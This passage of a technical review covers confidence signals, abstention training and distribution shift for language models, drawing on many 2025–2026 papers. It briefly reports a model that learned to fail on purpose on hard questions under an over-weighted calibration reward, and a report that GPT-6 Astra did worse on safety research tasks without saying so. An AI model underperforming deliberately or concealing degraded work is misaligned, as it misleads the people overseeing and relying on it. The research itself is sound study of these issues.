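Whether self-checking beats token probability depends on the questions and on how researchers combine the probabilities. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared the two methods on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at 80% coverage. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the selective risk was 27.1% with self-checking and 36.9% with the average token log-probability. On TruthfulQA, self-checking gave 39.5%, better than the average log-probability (44.4%) but worse than the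 summed log-probability (37.5%). Self-checking can also add almost no information. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), a model rated its own answers to 300 mathematics problems, using fewer than eight tokens per problem. Its confidence had a correlation of 0.02 with correctness, and 62.4% of the 221 highest-rated answers were right.

### Sensitivity to rewrites

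In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) compared two signals based on rewriting the question with other signals on six benchmarks. The first measures whether answers stay the same when the question is paraphrased. The second, called C3, adds a neutral sentence before the question and compares 30 answers to the original with 30 answers to the altered versions. For example, they put "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend" before a word problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. The table shows average discrimination for 16 models on four of the benchmarks.

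| Questions | Stated confidence | Agreement | Paraphrases | Added sentence (C3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (school arithmetic) | 0.532 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| School statistics | 0.496 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.528 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.490 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |

Paraphrasing did slightly worse than repeating the question unchanged on all six benchmarks, possibly because some paraphrases changed the meaning. Adding a neutral sentence did better on all six, but part of the improvement may come from additional sampling, since this method requires 60 answers per question and measuring agreement requires only the 30 answers to the original question. None of these signals works well everywhere, as the low figures for school statistics show.

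Stated confidence was close to chance in Wu and colleagues' tests but useful in Del and colleagues' tests. The most likely explanation is that they tested different models. Wu and colleagues left most models with heavy reasoning out of their main comparison because of the cost, while Del and colleagues tested only reasoning models. This explanation fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that reasoning training usually improves stated confidence.

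None of these studies compares sensitivity to rewrites with a verifier, or ranks stated confidence, token probability, agreement, rewrites and verifiers at the same coverage and computation. Wu et al. and Del et al. report discrimination but not selective risk at a fixed coverage. Lee et al. fix the coverage but did not ask models to state their confidence as a percentage or test rewrites. A direct comparison on research problems would also need far more graded answers than *First Proof* has produced.

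## Can training teach a model to admit that it cannot solve a problem?

Selective prediction filters a model's answers after the model has written them. Developers can also train the model itself to decline problems that it can't solve, but the usual training reward discourages this. It gives 0 points for both a wrong answer and an abstention, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in 2025 that this is one reason why language models hallucinate, or confidently state falsehoods. They blame tests as well as training, because a benchmark that counts only correct answers ranks a model that guesses above one that admits ignorance. Their remedy, which Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) set out in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, is to choose a confidence threshold $t$ and subtract $t/(1-t)$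 points for a wrong answer. An abstention still earns 0. A model that is right with probability $p$ then gains by answering if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > t$$

This is Chow's rule expressed as a reward. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. With a threshold of 50%, it loses 1 point, which gives the common reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. A model that maximizes this common reward declines exactly the problems it solves less than half the time.

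In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained three small and medium-sized models on factual questions, with and without a penalty for wrong answers. They then scored the models on a scale that includes the penalty. Training with the penalty improved the score in all six combinations of model and question set. But in five of the six, the model still scored below the zero it would have received for abstaining every time.

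### What reasoning training did to abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. One example is how much of a drug to give a dog when the dose per kilogram is given but the dog's weight is not. The mathematics and science questions are ordinary test problems with everything before the final question deleted.

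In a comparison of two reasoning models with the models they were built from, reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where the training had raised accuracy. The reasoning often contained expressions of doubt that were missing from the final answer. Giving one of the models, s1.1, a larger reasoning budget raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. OpenAI's o1 showed no clear pattern.

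These two models learned mainly by imitating other models' reasoning, so the reward can only have affected them indirectly. Better evidence comes from Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Training on examples, and then on preferences between pairs of responses, increased abstention on most kinds of question. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, reduced abstention, as expected from the argument about incentives.

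All the models in the study are now old, and it measured abstention only on questions that have no definite answer as posed.

### Turning failed attempts into refusals

*Knowing When to Quit* deals with well-posed problems that may be too hard for the model. In its Countdown puzzles, a model must use three to eight numbers to reach a target, and more numbers make a puzzle harder. Five open models almost never refused a puzzle unless the prompt allowed refusal. Even when it did, they went ahead instead of refusing on more than 80% of the hardest puzzles that they failed.

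Most failures looked like solutions. For a target of 17, one model offered

$$\bigl(67 - (8 \times 6 + 12/6)\bigr) + (74-74)\times(88-10)$$

The expression equals 17 but uses the number 6 twice. The model had listed the numbers and written that each appeared once. In other cases, it either repeated the same steps or kept trying until it ran out of tokens.

To see whether refusals matched ability, the researchers sampled several responses to each puzzle from Qwen3-32B and called a puzzle solvable if more than half were right. In 20% of cases, the model answered a puzzle it couldn't solve, and in 3.4% it refused one it could. On the hardest puzzles, it refused only about 30% of those it couldn't solve and refused about 10% of those it could. Attempts at puzzles it couldn't solve took two to three times as many tokens as refusals.

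The paper's remedy, CaRL (capability-aligned reinforcement learning), starts with the reward of +1, 0 and −1. Terven and colleagues point out that the penalty for wrong answers has no effect if the model answers on every attempt at a question, because training compares those attempts with one another. With 4 right answers and 12 wrong ones, for example, subtracting the group's average from each score and dividing by the group's spread gives the same result whether a wrong answer scores 0 or −1.

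CaRL therefore makes refusals out of failures. It takes each wrong attempt, keeps the reasoning up to the final answer, and replaces the answer with an apology and a short summary of what the model tried. This edited version earns 0 and joins the original in the training batch. If $k$ of $G$ attempts are right, the batch contains $k$ scores of +1, $G-k$ scores of −1 and $G-k$ scores of 0, so the average is

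$$\frac{2k-G}{2G-k}$$

Training makes refusals more likely if fewer than half the attempts are right, because the average is then negative, and less likely if more than half are right.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on 3,000 puzzles with four, six or eight numbers. Their main measure is the futile rate, the share of failures in which the model gave a wrong answer instead of refusing. It fell from 65.5% to 7.0% for the 8B model and from 78.6% to 1.0% for the 14B model. A model that refused every puzzle would have a futile rate of zero, so accuracy and refusal rates matter too. The last two columns below are calculated from the published accuracy and refusal rates.

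| Model and training | Correct | Refused | Wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before | 59.7% | 13.9% | 26.4% | 30.7% |
| 8B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 64.1% | 0.3% | 35.6% | 35.7% |
| 8B, new reward without edited refusals | 62.7% | 0.5% | 36.8% | 37.0% |
| 8B, CaRL | 61.0% | 37.2% | 1.8% | 2.9% |
| 14B, before | 63.3% | 7.9% | 28.9% | 31.3% |
| 14B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 56.4% | 2.2% | 41.4% | 42.3% |
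| 14B, new reward without edited refusals | 68.2% | 24.6% | 7.2% | 9.6% |
| 14B, CaRL | 67.3% | 32.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

CaRL removed almost all wrong answers without lowering accuracy below its starting point. The reward alone worked fairly well for the 14B model but failed for the 8B model, perhaps because the smaller model produced too few refusals to learn from. The paper is inconsistent here, since according to its text untrained models never refuse. The paper's futile rate of 7.0% is also higher than the 4.7% implied by the other columns of the table.

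A refusal of this kind reports a failed search. In one example, the 8 numbers were 99, 68, 52, 37, 65, 8, 90 and 44, and the target was 151. The trained model got no closer than 89 and said that it couldn't solve the puzzle. A solution does exist:

$$(65+90) + \frac{44 - 8\times(52+37)}{99+68} = 151$$

The model was right to say that it had found no solution, but it would have been wrong to say that there was none.

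This training is hardly needed for Countdown, because a short program can check any expression. CaRL matters if it also makes models better at refusing problems that have no such check. The researchers tested the trained models on Sudoku, and the 8B model on AIME 2024 and GPQA. The AIME and GPQA refusal rates below are calculated from a published score that counts a refusal as half a correct answer.

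| Task | Model | Correct | Refused | Wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 8B | 46.9% → 46.3% | 10.6% → 36.6% | 42.5% → 17.1% | 48% → 27% |
| Sudoku | 14B | 50.8% → 44.9% | 18.6% → 38.9% | 30.6% → 16.3% | 38% → 27% |
| AIME 2024 | 8B | 75.4% → 74.6% | 0% → 7.9% | 24.6% → 17.5% | 25% → 19% |
| GPQA | 8B | 59.9% → 58.3% | 0% → 18.7% | 40.2% → 23.0% | 40% → 28% |

The GPQA result is the most encouraging. After training only on number puzzles, the model declined to answer in 18.7% of its responses to these science questions. Wrong answers fell by 17.2 percentage points and correct answers by 1.5, so about nine in ten refusals seem to have replaced a wrong answer. On Sudoku, though, more than a quarter of the answers the model still gave were wrong, compared with 3% or less on Countdown.

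Training on examples alone transferred far worse. The researchers fine-tuned the same models on a fixed collection of correct solutions and refusals. The resulting 8B model did reasonably well on Countdown, but on Sudoku it refused 95% of the time and solved none of the puzzles.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A refusal applies one threshold to every user. A stated confidence lets users choose their own, and developers can reward a model for stating it accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues proposed a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which subtracts the Brier score from the reward for a correct answer:

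$$R = y - (y-c)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. If the model is right with probability $p$, its average reward is

$$p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)\,c^2$$

The expected reward is largest when the model's stated chance of success, $c$, equals its true chance, $p$, and the reward is then $p^2$. The model therefore does best by stating its chance of success accurately and making that chance as high as possible.

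Tan and colleagues show that this reward is closely related to the penalty Kalai and colleagues proposed. A model that states 70% confidence is in effect agreeing to answer at every threshold below 70% and abstain at every threshold above it. Averaging the penalized scores over all thresholds $t$, with weight $2(1-t)$, gives exactly the RLCR reward.

The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. With the Brier score alone, a model that states its true probability $p$ of being right receives $-p(1-p)$ on average, which is zero if it is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. It can get this perfect score by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence. When Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on this reward alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four data sets.

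Doubling the weight of the Brier score produced a subtler failure. An honest attempt earns $2p^2 - p$, which is negative for $p$ below 50%, so on hard questions the model gets a higher reward for failing deliberately. On a reading task with some of the source texts removed, accuracy on the hardest questions was 9.6%, compared with 21.0% after training for correctness alone. On the easiest questions it was 53.0%, compared with 62.7%. The model gave up almost entirely on one set of mathematics problems, though it could have solved about half of the easier ones, while its accuracy on another set hardly changed. With the normal weight, accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training on all four sets.

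A model that replies "Unknown" with 0% confidence at least discloses its failure. But OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research tasks without saying so. Calibration on ordinary errors does not address this problem.

### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that rewarding accuracy and calibration together creates a conflict. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B from about 88% to above 98%. For an overconfident model, they derive

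$$\langle \nabla J_{\text{acc}},\, \nabla J_{\text{cal}} \rangle = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\text{Cov}(R, \phi)$$

The left side compares the change to the model that raises accuracy fastest with the change that improves calibration fastest. A negative value means that the two changes partly oppose each other. On the right, $\ell$ is the calibration loss, $R$ is correctness and $\phi$ is the confidence attached to a response. The first factor is positive because raising an overconfident model's confidence increases the loss. The covariance is positive if right answers tend to have higher confidence. Making right answers more likely then also raises average confidence, but an overconfident model needs lower confidence to be better calibrated.

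The derivation assumes that the accuracy that confidence should match is fixed. But training also raises accuracy, which by itself brings an overconfident model closer to calibration, so the conflict may be weaker in practice. Even if accuracy and calibration do conflict at one moment in training, that doesn't mean the final model must sacrifice one for the other. The RLCR reward is highest for a model that is both accurate and calibrated.

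Ma and colleagues' own method, DCPO, has the model write its reasoning and answer first and its confidence afterwards. Correctness determines the reward for the reasoning and answer, while the reward for the confidence depends on how close the stated confidence is to a mixture of the success rate across all attempts at the question and the result of the current attempt. On five mathematics sets, DCPO reached an average accuracy of 60.8% with a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR.

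Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, see the main obstacle elsewhere. Before this kind of training, the three models they examined gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses, and their wrong answers had high confidence too. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries. If the model states confidence $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the training signal for that value is

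$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where $u_i$ is the average reward for stating $c_i$ and $J$ is the average over all values. A value that the model states once in a thousand responses gets a thousandth of the signal, however well it would have paid. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B was still far too confident on hard problems. Its success rate was 39.1% lower on the harder of two mathematics sets, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

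CalibSFT teaches the model to use the whole range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning begins. It samples 50 responses per question and gives each a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own result, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model solves a question 40% of the time, a right response gets a target of 70% and a wrong one 20%, so the targets average 40% across all responses. The training set has the same number of examples for each target value. The model learns to state its confidence from all of them, but learns the reasoning only from the correct ones.

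Starting reinforcement learning from CalibSFT improved calibration and discrimination for all five methods tested. With RLCR, the calibration error on mathematics fell from 0.145 to 0.086, discrimination rose from 0.824 to 0.863, and accuracy rose by about two points. On general questions, which were not part of the training, the calibration error fell from 0.312 to 0.182, but discrimination rose only from 0.694 to 0.713.

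In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) object that RLCR ignores the reasoning behind an answer. They have the model report two confidences, $c_r$ in its reasoning and $c_a$ in its answer, and subtract a further penalty from the RLCR reward, proportional to $(c_a - c_r)^2$ if the answer is right and to $c_r^2$ if it is wrong. Nobody grades the reasoning during training, so $c_r$ remains the model's own report. For Qwen3-8B, discrimination was 0.83 on mathematics, compared with 0.76 for RLCR, and 0.69 on other subjects, compared with 0.66. For Qwen2.5-7B on those other subjects, both methods reached only 0.54, little better than chance.

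All three papers compare RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics. Each cell in the table gives the result of ordinary training first, then RLCR's.

| Study and model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 57.4% → 56.5% | 0.37 → 0.14 | 0.53 → 0.75 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 64.2% → 65.3% | 0.32 → 0.14 | 0.73 → 0.82 |
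| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | 66.6% → 66.0% | 0.32 → 0.16 | 0.66 → 0.76 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% → 54.8% | 0.40 → 0.22 | 0.45 → 0.58 |
| Lee and Lee, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59.5% → 52.1% | 0.35 → 0.29 | 0.51 → 0.80 |

The papers all report that RLCR improves both calibration and discrimination, so it does more than relabel the same confidence. Their results on accuracy differ. Ma and colleagues emphasize the AIME 2024 problems, where accuracy was 40.0% with ordinary training and 32.8% with RLCR. But when both models had to state a confidence, RLCR was more accurate on three of their five sets. For Qwen3-8B, RLCR lowered average accuracy by at most about one percentage point, and Wang and colleagues found a small gain. But the Llama model lost more than seven points, so developers should measure the effect on accuracy for each model.

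### Better abstention or better answers?

A model that gives fewer wrong answers after training may have learned to abstain at the right moments, or it may just know more answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, separate the two effects. For a system with coverage $c$, they write the selective risk as

$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

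Here $r_0$ is the original model's error rate without abstention. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of errors that training corrected, as a share of the questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of abstentions that were on questions the original model got wrong.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and two systems are built on it. Each system abstains on 30 questions, including 24 that the original model got wrong. That leaves 16 errors among 70 answers, a selective risk of 23%. If training has also taught one system the right answers to four of those 16 questions, its selective risk is 17%. This makes it look better at abstaining, even though it chooses when to abstain no better than the other system.

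Zhang and colleagues tested TruthRL, which uses the reward of +1, 0 and −1, on three models and three sets of factual questions. On average, 84.3% of its abstentions were on questions that the original model got wrong. Using semantic entropy to filter the original model's answers, set to answer the same share of questions, gave 84.6%. TruthRL's advantage came from better answers. Filtering by the answer's average log-probability gave only 59.5%, so comparing TruthRL with that filter alone would have made its abstention look much better.

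They then trained the same models only for accuracy and used a probe to decide which answers to withhold. At the same coverage as TruthRL, the average selective risk was 26.0%, compared with 26.9% for TruthRL and 31.3% for the original models with semantic entropy. Most of the advantage over TruthRL came from Qwen3-8B, and the other two models did slightly worse than TruthRL on average.

Another advantage of the separate filter is that a user can change its threshold at any time. The share of questions a trained model answers is hard to change, even with new training. Under TruthRL's scheme, rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 for abstaining should lead a model to answer only when its confidence exceeds 25%, 50% and 75%, respectively. But Qwen3-8B answered 79%, 78% and 77% of TriviaQA questions under these three rewards, so it had evidently not learned to follow the incentive closely. However, a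 model that abstains by itself needs only one response, while semantic entropy needs several and a probe needs access to the activations.

The objection applies less directly to CaRL. On Countdown, its 8B model gained only 1.3 points in accuracy while wrong answers fell by almost 25 points, so better answering can't explain the drop. On GPQA, accuracy fell slightly. But *Knowing When to Quit* does not compare CaRL with a probe or a vote at the same coverage, so either one might have filtered out as many errors without special training.

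A separate filter also did better in Terven and colleagues' main experiment. They trained a copy of Qwen3-14B to judge whether the original model's answers were correct. On TriviaQA, this filter accepted 30.9% of the answers, of which 14.5% were wrong. Filtering by the original model's own judgment accepted 20.2%, of which 23.0% were wrong. With four versions of reinforcement learning with penalties, 22% to 31% of the accepted answers were wrong, and the comparisons between the versions were inconclusive. Each version used only 504 training questions, so a longer run might have done better. On a second set of factual questions, NQ-Open, the trained filter accepted 9.5% of the answers, of which 43% were wrong. Under the researchers' penalties, abstaining on every question would have scored higher.

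## What happens to the signals when the problems change?

Suppose a developer tunes an abstention threshold on a mixture of easy and hard problems. Of the answers that pass, 80% are to easy problems, and 2% of those are wrong. The other 20% are to hard problems, and 17% of those are wrong. The selective risk is

$$0.8 \times 2\% + 0.2 \times 17\% = 5\%$$

Later, users bring harder problems and the proportions reverse:

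$$0.2 \times 2\% + 0.8 \times 17\% = 14\%$$

The model, the threshold and the error rate on each kind of problem have not changed. If accepted answers to easy and hard problems have similar scores, one cannot tell from the scores that the risk has almost tripled.

Warnings about competence are inevitably used on problems unlike those they were tuned on. Developers must tune them on problems whose answers graders can check, such as competition questions, but users need them most on problems whose answers nobody knows yet, where errors are also hardest to notice.

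### Four kinds of change

The topic can change, for example when a developer tunes a signal on algebra and users ask about topology. The difficulty can change, as in the example. The wording can change while the problem stays the same, for instance if users write in another language. The model can also change when its provider updates it or gives it a new tool.

Statisticians classify these changes by what stays the same. In a covariate shift, the mix of problems changes but the model's success rate on each problem doesn't. In a conditional shift, the success rate on the same problem changes, as it can after an update. The type of shift depends partly on what the developer records. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on many problems and is right on 98% of those in algebra and 60% of those in topology. If the developer records only the confidence, a move from algebra to topology looks like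 a conditional shift, because accuracy at 90% confidence falls from 98% to 60%. If the developer also records the topic, it is a covariate shift, which is easier to correct.

Changing the settings a model runs with can make a signal less reliable, even when the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions and the trained weights fixed and changed only the numerical precision and the temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads its probabilities. Their conformal method uses a tuned threshold to select a set of options that should include the right answer 90% of the time. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, the sets for eight small models included the right answer 90.2% of the time when the threshold was tuned at the same settings. When the threshold came from other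 settings, the average fell to 63.9%, and the worst result was 50.8%.

The effect varied between models and question sets, and some mismatches made the answer sets needlessly large instead. A developer who knows that the settings have changed can rerun the graded questions and compute a new threshold. One who doesn't know can tune a threshold for each possible setting and use the most cautious one. Doula and Mühlhäuser prove that this restores the guarantee for all of those settings.

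### Reweighting the graded examples

Conformal guarantees assume that graded and new examples are exchangeable, and they weaken only slightly if this assumption fails slightly. The total variation distance between two sources is the largest difference in the probability of any event between them, so no error rate can rise by more than this distance. In the opening example the distance is 0.6, so the new risk is at most 65%, although the true figure is 14%. If the new problems have nothing in common with the old ones, the distance is 1 and the limit is useless.

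*C-GRPO* (2026) applies a bound of this type to a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on GSM8K's school problems, with a conformal target of 88%. The achieved rate stayed well above the bound even on GPQA Diamond. But a user can't normally compute such a bound, because the number of samples needed to test whether two sources are close can grow exponentially with the number of features.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for the change instead of bounding it. They give each graded example $x$ the weight

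$$w(x) = \frac{\text{frequency of } x \text{ among new problems}}{\text{frequency of } x \text{ among graded problems}}$$

In the opening example, each easy problem gets a weight of $0.2/0.8 = 1/4$ and each hard one a weight of $0.8/0.2 = 4$. The weighted error rate gives the new risk, 14%, which the developer can calculate without grading another answer.

The correction makes the graded set less informative. If it contains 240 accepted answers to easy problems and 60 to hard ones, a common rule of thumb gives an effective sample size of

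$$\hat{n} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{\left(240 \cdot \frac{1}{4} + 60 \cdot 4\right)^2}{240 \cdot \frac{1}{16} + 60 \cdot 16} \approx 92$$

The 300 graded answers are worth about 92, because most of the information now comes from the 60 hard ones.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, using intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. After an artificial covariate shift, ordinary intervals contained it only 82.2% of the time. Using the exact weights raised this to 90.8%, but the results varied more between trials.

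Reweighting requires the success rate on each problem to stay the same, and the developer must know the weights or estimate them from many ungraded problems. Every kind of new problem must also appear among the graded ones. If nobody has graded any topology problems, calculating the weight for topology requires dividing by zero. Reweighting school problems therefore can't show how a model will do on research problems unlike any of them.

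### Rejecting unfamiliar problems

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows the new examples to come from anywhere, even from an adversary. The program receives labelled training examples and the unlabelled new examples, and may reject any of the latter.

Suppose the correct label of a number is 1 inside some unknown interval and 0 outside it. The training examples at 1 and 8 are labeled 0, and those at 3 and 5 are labeled 1. The interval must start between 1 and 3 and end between 5 and 8. If the program rejects new points in those two gaps, it makes no errors, wherever the new points are.

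If every training example has the label 0, the interval could lie in any gap between them, just as a spike can lie between a quadrature program's sample points. The program therefore needs to see the new, unlabelled points and be able to abstain. It abstains on every gap that contains more than $k$ of the new points and answers 0 elsewhere. Because the interval fits into a single gap, the program makes at most $k$ errors.

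Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for any class of functions with limited flexibility, as long as the true function belongs to the class. With enough examples, the program rejects at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of problems like the old ones, and it accepts and wrongly answers at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the new problems. They can't set a fixed limit on how many new problems it rejects, since rejecting all of them may be the right response.

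The limit on errors is also weaker than a limit on selective risk, because it counts errors as a share of all new problems. If the program rejects 95% of them and gives wrong answers to 2%, it meets a limit of 2%, even though 40% of its answers are wrong.

### Certify or decline

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) studies algorithms that can reject a whole set of new problems. The algorithm receives labelled training examples and unlabelled new ones. With high probability, its classifier's error rate must be at most $\varepsilon$ on a new set it accepts, and it must accept the new set if those examples come from the same source as the training examples. Without the second condition, an algorithm could meet the first by rejecting every set.

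One of their algorithms compares moments, which are averages of the features and of their products. If each problem had two features, length and number of symbols, the algorithm would compare the average length, the average squared length, the average product of the two features, and so on. If any average differs too much between the old and new sets, the algorithm rejects the new set. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the labels of the old examples and classifies the new ones by the polynomial's sign. For certain classes of functions, similar moments guarantee that a low error on the old examples carries over to the new ones.

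This is the closest statistical analogue of an a posteriori error bound. The algorithm computes its certificate from the problems at hand and assumes nothing about how they were chosen. If the test fails, the algorithm issues no certificate, much as Rump's method sometimes returns no bound. However, like the guarantees for abstention rules, the certificate applies to an average over many problems, not to a single answer.

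The saturation constant $\beta$ has a counterpart, $\lambda$, which is the smallest total error that any single function in the class makes on the two sets. It is above zero when no function fits both sets perfectly. Klivans and colleagues prove that every algorithm's guarantee must include a term proportional to $\lambda$. But computing $\lambda$ requires the correct labels of the new problems, which the user doesn't have.

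Several obstacles prevent anyone from applying this to a reasoning model. The algorithms train their own simple classifiers and can't certify an existing model. The 2023 results cover functions such as halfspaces, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, and assume the training data has a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient algorithms for neural networks, but only for a fixed number of layers. One of the running times has an exponent that doubles with each extra layer, and a large language model has dozens of layers.

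Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that, without the assumptions about training data, an efficient algorithm that rejects whole sets could be converted into one that rejects individual problems. Computer scientists believe that rejecting individual problems is intractable in this setting, even for halfspaces. If they are right, rejecting whole sets is intractable too. For halfspaces, the difficulty disappears if the algorithm can get labels for examples it chooses.

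An algorithm can meet the two conditions and still reject a set because of a trivial difference. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) therefore studies a tolerant version, which must also accept sets that differ only slightly.

A more realistic use would be to certify a small program that predicts a reasoning model's errors from a few features, such as agreement and length. The user would still need a batch of new problems, and $\lambda$ could be large if the features relate to errors differently in the new subject.

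### From image classifiers to language models

Researchers documented the problem before reasoning models existed. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained classifiers on ordinary images and tested them on increasingly distorted ones. Temperature scaling gave good calibration on ordinary images, but calibration error rose considerably as the distortion increased. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks remained better calibrated, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

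Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, measured the loss in coverage by training a model on one set of reading questions and testing it on an equal mixture of that set and an unfamiliar one. At a required accuracy of 80%, the model could answer 48% of the questions using its own probabilities, compared with 75% using a perfect signal. A separate error predictor raised coverage to 54% when trained only on familiar questions, and to 56% when half of its training data came from a third set, so training on one kind of unfamiliar question helped a little with another.

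Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran a more detailed test in *SHIFT-JEV*, using small language models that choose from a list of options and give each a probability. They fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3 on four tasks, corrected the probabilities with temperature scaling, and tested the models on changed tasks. The changes included new topics, up to 77 options, different frequencies of the correct options, requests that could fall outside every listed category, and altered lists of options. To set a threshold, they tried candidates from strict to permissive and stopped at the first that failed a binomial limit. The table shows averages for the original tasks and for nine changed ones, with coverage at a target selective risk of 10%.

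| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.5% → 64.2% | 91.4% → 80.1% |
| Calibration error | 0.018 → 0.087 | 0.038 → 0.078 |
| Coverage | 51% → 33% | 93% → 60% |

Average selective risk on the changed tasks was 5.2% for the smaller model and 6.2% for the larger, well within the target. But the risk exceeded 10% in 4 of the smaller model's 27 tests (nine tasks across three training runs) and in 6 of the larger model's 27.

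The failures depended on whether the models were confident when wrong. On 77 types of banking request, the smaller model was right only 19% of the time, and the system correctly abstained on almost everything. MMLU exam questions were more dangerous because they resembled familiar ones. In a simulated stream of these questions, a simpler version of the system let the larger model answer 66.5%, and 16.0% of those answers were wrong.

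Discrimination on the changed tasks was 0.75 to 0.76 for the smaller model and 0.80 to 0.81 for the larger, almost regardless of the score used, but the choice of score affected the risk. With the same procedure for setting the threshold, the smaller model exceeded the 10% limit in 15 of 27 tests when it used the highest option probability, compared with 5 when it used a learned score that also included the number of options and the lead over the runner-up. A signal can therefore rank answers well within each task and still be unsuitable for a common threshold. Saeed and colleagues suggest that one threshold on the highest probability doesn't carry over between tasks with very different numbers of options.

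### Calibration and discrimination fail separately

If problems become harder but the signal still behaves the same way on right answers and on wrong ones, discrimination doesn't change. Calibration does. Let $\pi$ be the old share of right answers and $\pi'$ the new one. A confidence of $p$ should then become $p'$, where

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

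The invented Model B is right 60% of the time overall, and 90% of the time when it gives 90% confidence. Suppose its overall success rate falls to 20%. The last factor in the formula is then $0.25/1.5$, or 1/6, so the odds that an answer given 90% confidence is right fall from 9 to 1.5, a probability of 60%. The model's discrimination remains 0.81, but four in ten of the answers that the old threshold lets through are now wrong. A developer who knows the new success rate can use this formula to correct the confidence.

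If the signal itself behaves differently on the new problems, discrimination falls too, and relabelling can't restore it. Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling did not make a cancer detection system better at choosing which images to classify when the images came from another hospital.

*Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026), which tested models on finding names in financial text, shows that the best signal on familiar data may not be the best when the data changes. The top probability from a model built only for this kind of labelling had a discrimination of 0.922 on familiar text, but only 0.633 on news and 0.615 on tweets. A probability from a small generative model had a lower discrimination on familiar text (0.801), but a higher one on news (0.690) and tweets (0.721).

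### The assumption behind each signal

Exact checks lose the least reliability when the problems change. A Lean certificate for a theorem in topology is as reliable as one for a theorem in algebra, because no one tuned Lean's kernel on examples. Models find fewer proofs in a harder subject, so coverage falls, but a certified proof is no less likely to be valid. Relying on a certificate also requires that the formal statement match the intended one, which is harder to ensure in a field with few formal definitions.

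The precision of a model-based verifier depends on the share of candidate answers that are correct, how often it accepts wrong answers, and how often it rejects correct ones. All three can change together on harder problems, and the user can't measure any of them without grading answers. For example, Aletheia's precision more than doubled between the Erdős problems and *First Proof*, though its agents had also improved.

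The rewrite test assumes that the rewrites preserve the meaning and that wrong answers are less stable than right ones. Saeed and colleagues tested the second assumption in an extreme case by deleting the correct option, so that every answer was wrong. When the remaining options were reordered, Qwen3-0.6B still chose the same one in 82% of cases, compared with 77% to 89% on altered lists that kept the correct option. Stability therefore gave almost no indication that the correct option was missing. The full abstention system, which included this signal for the smaller model, abstained on only 40% of the questions with no correct option.

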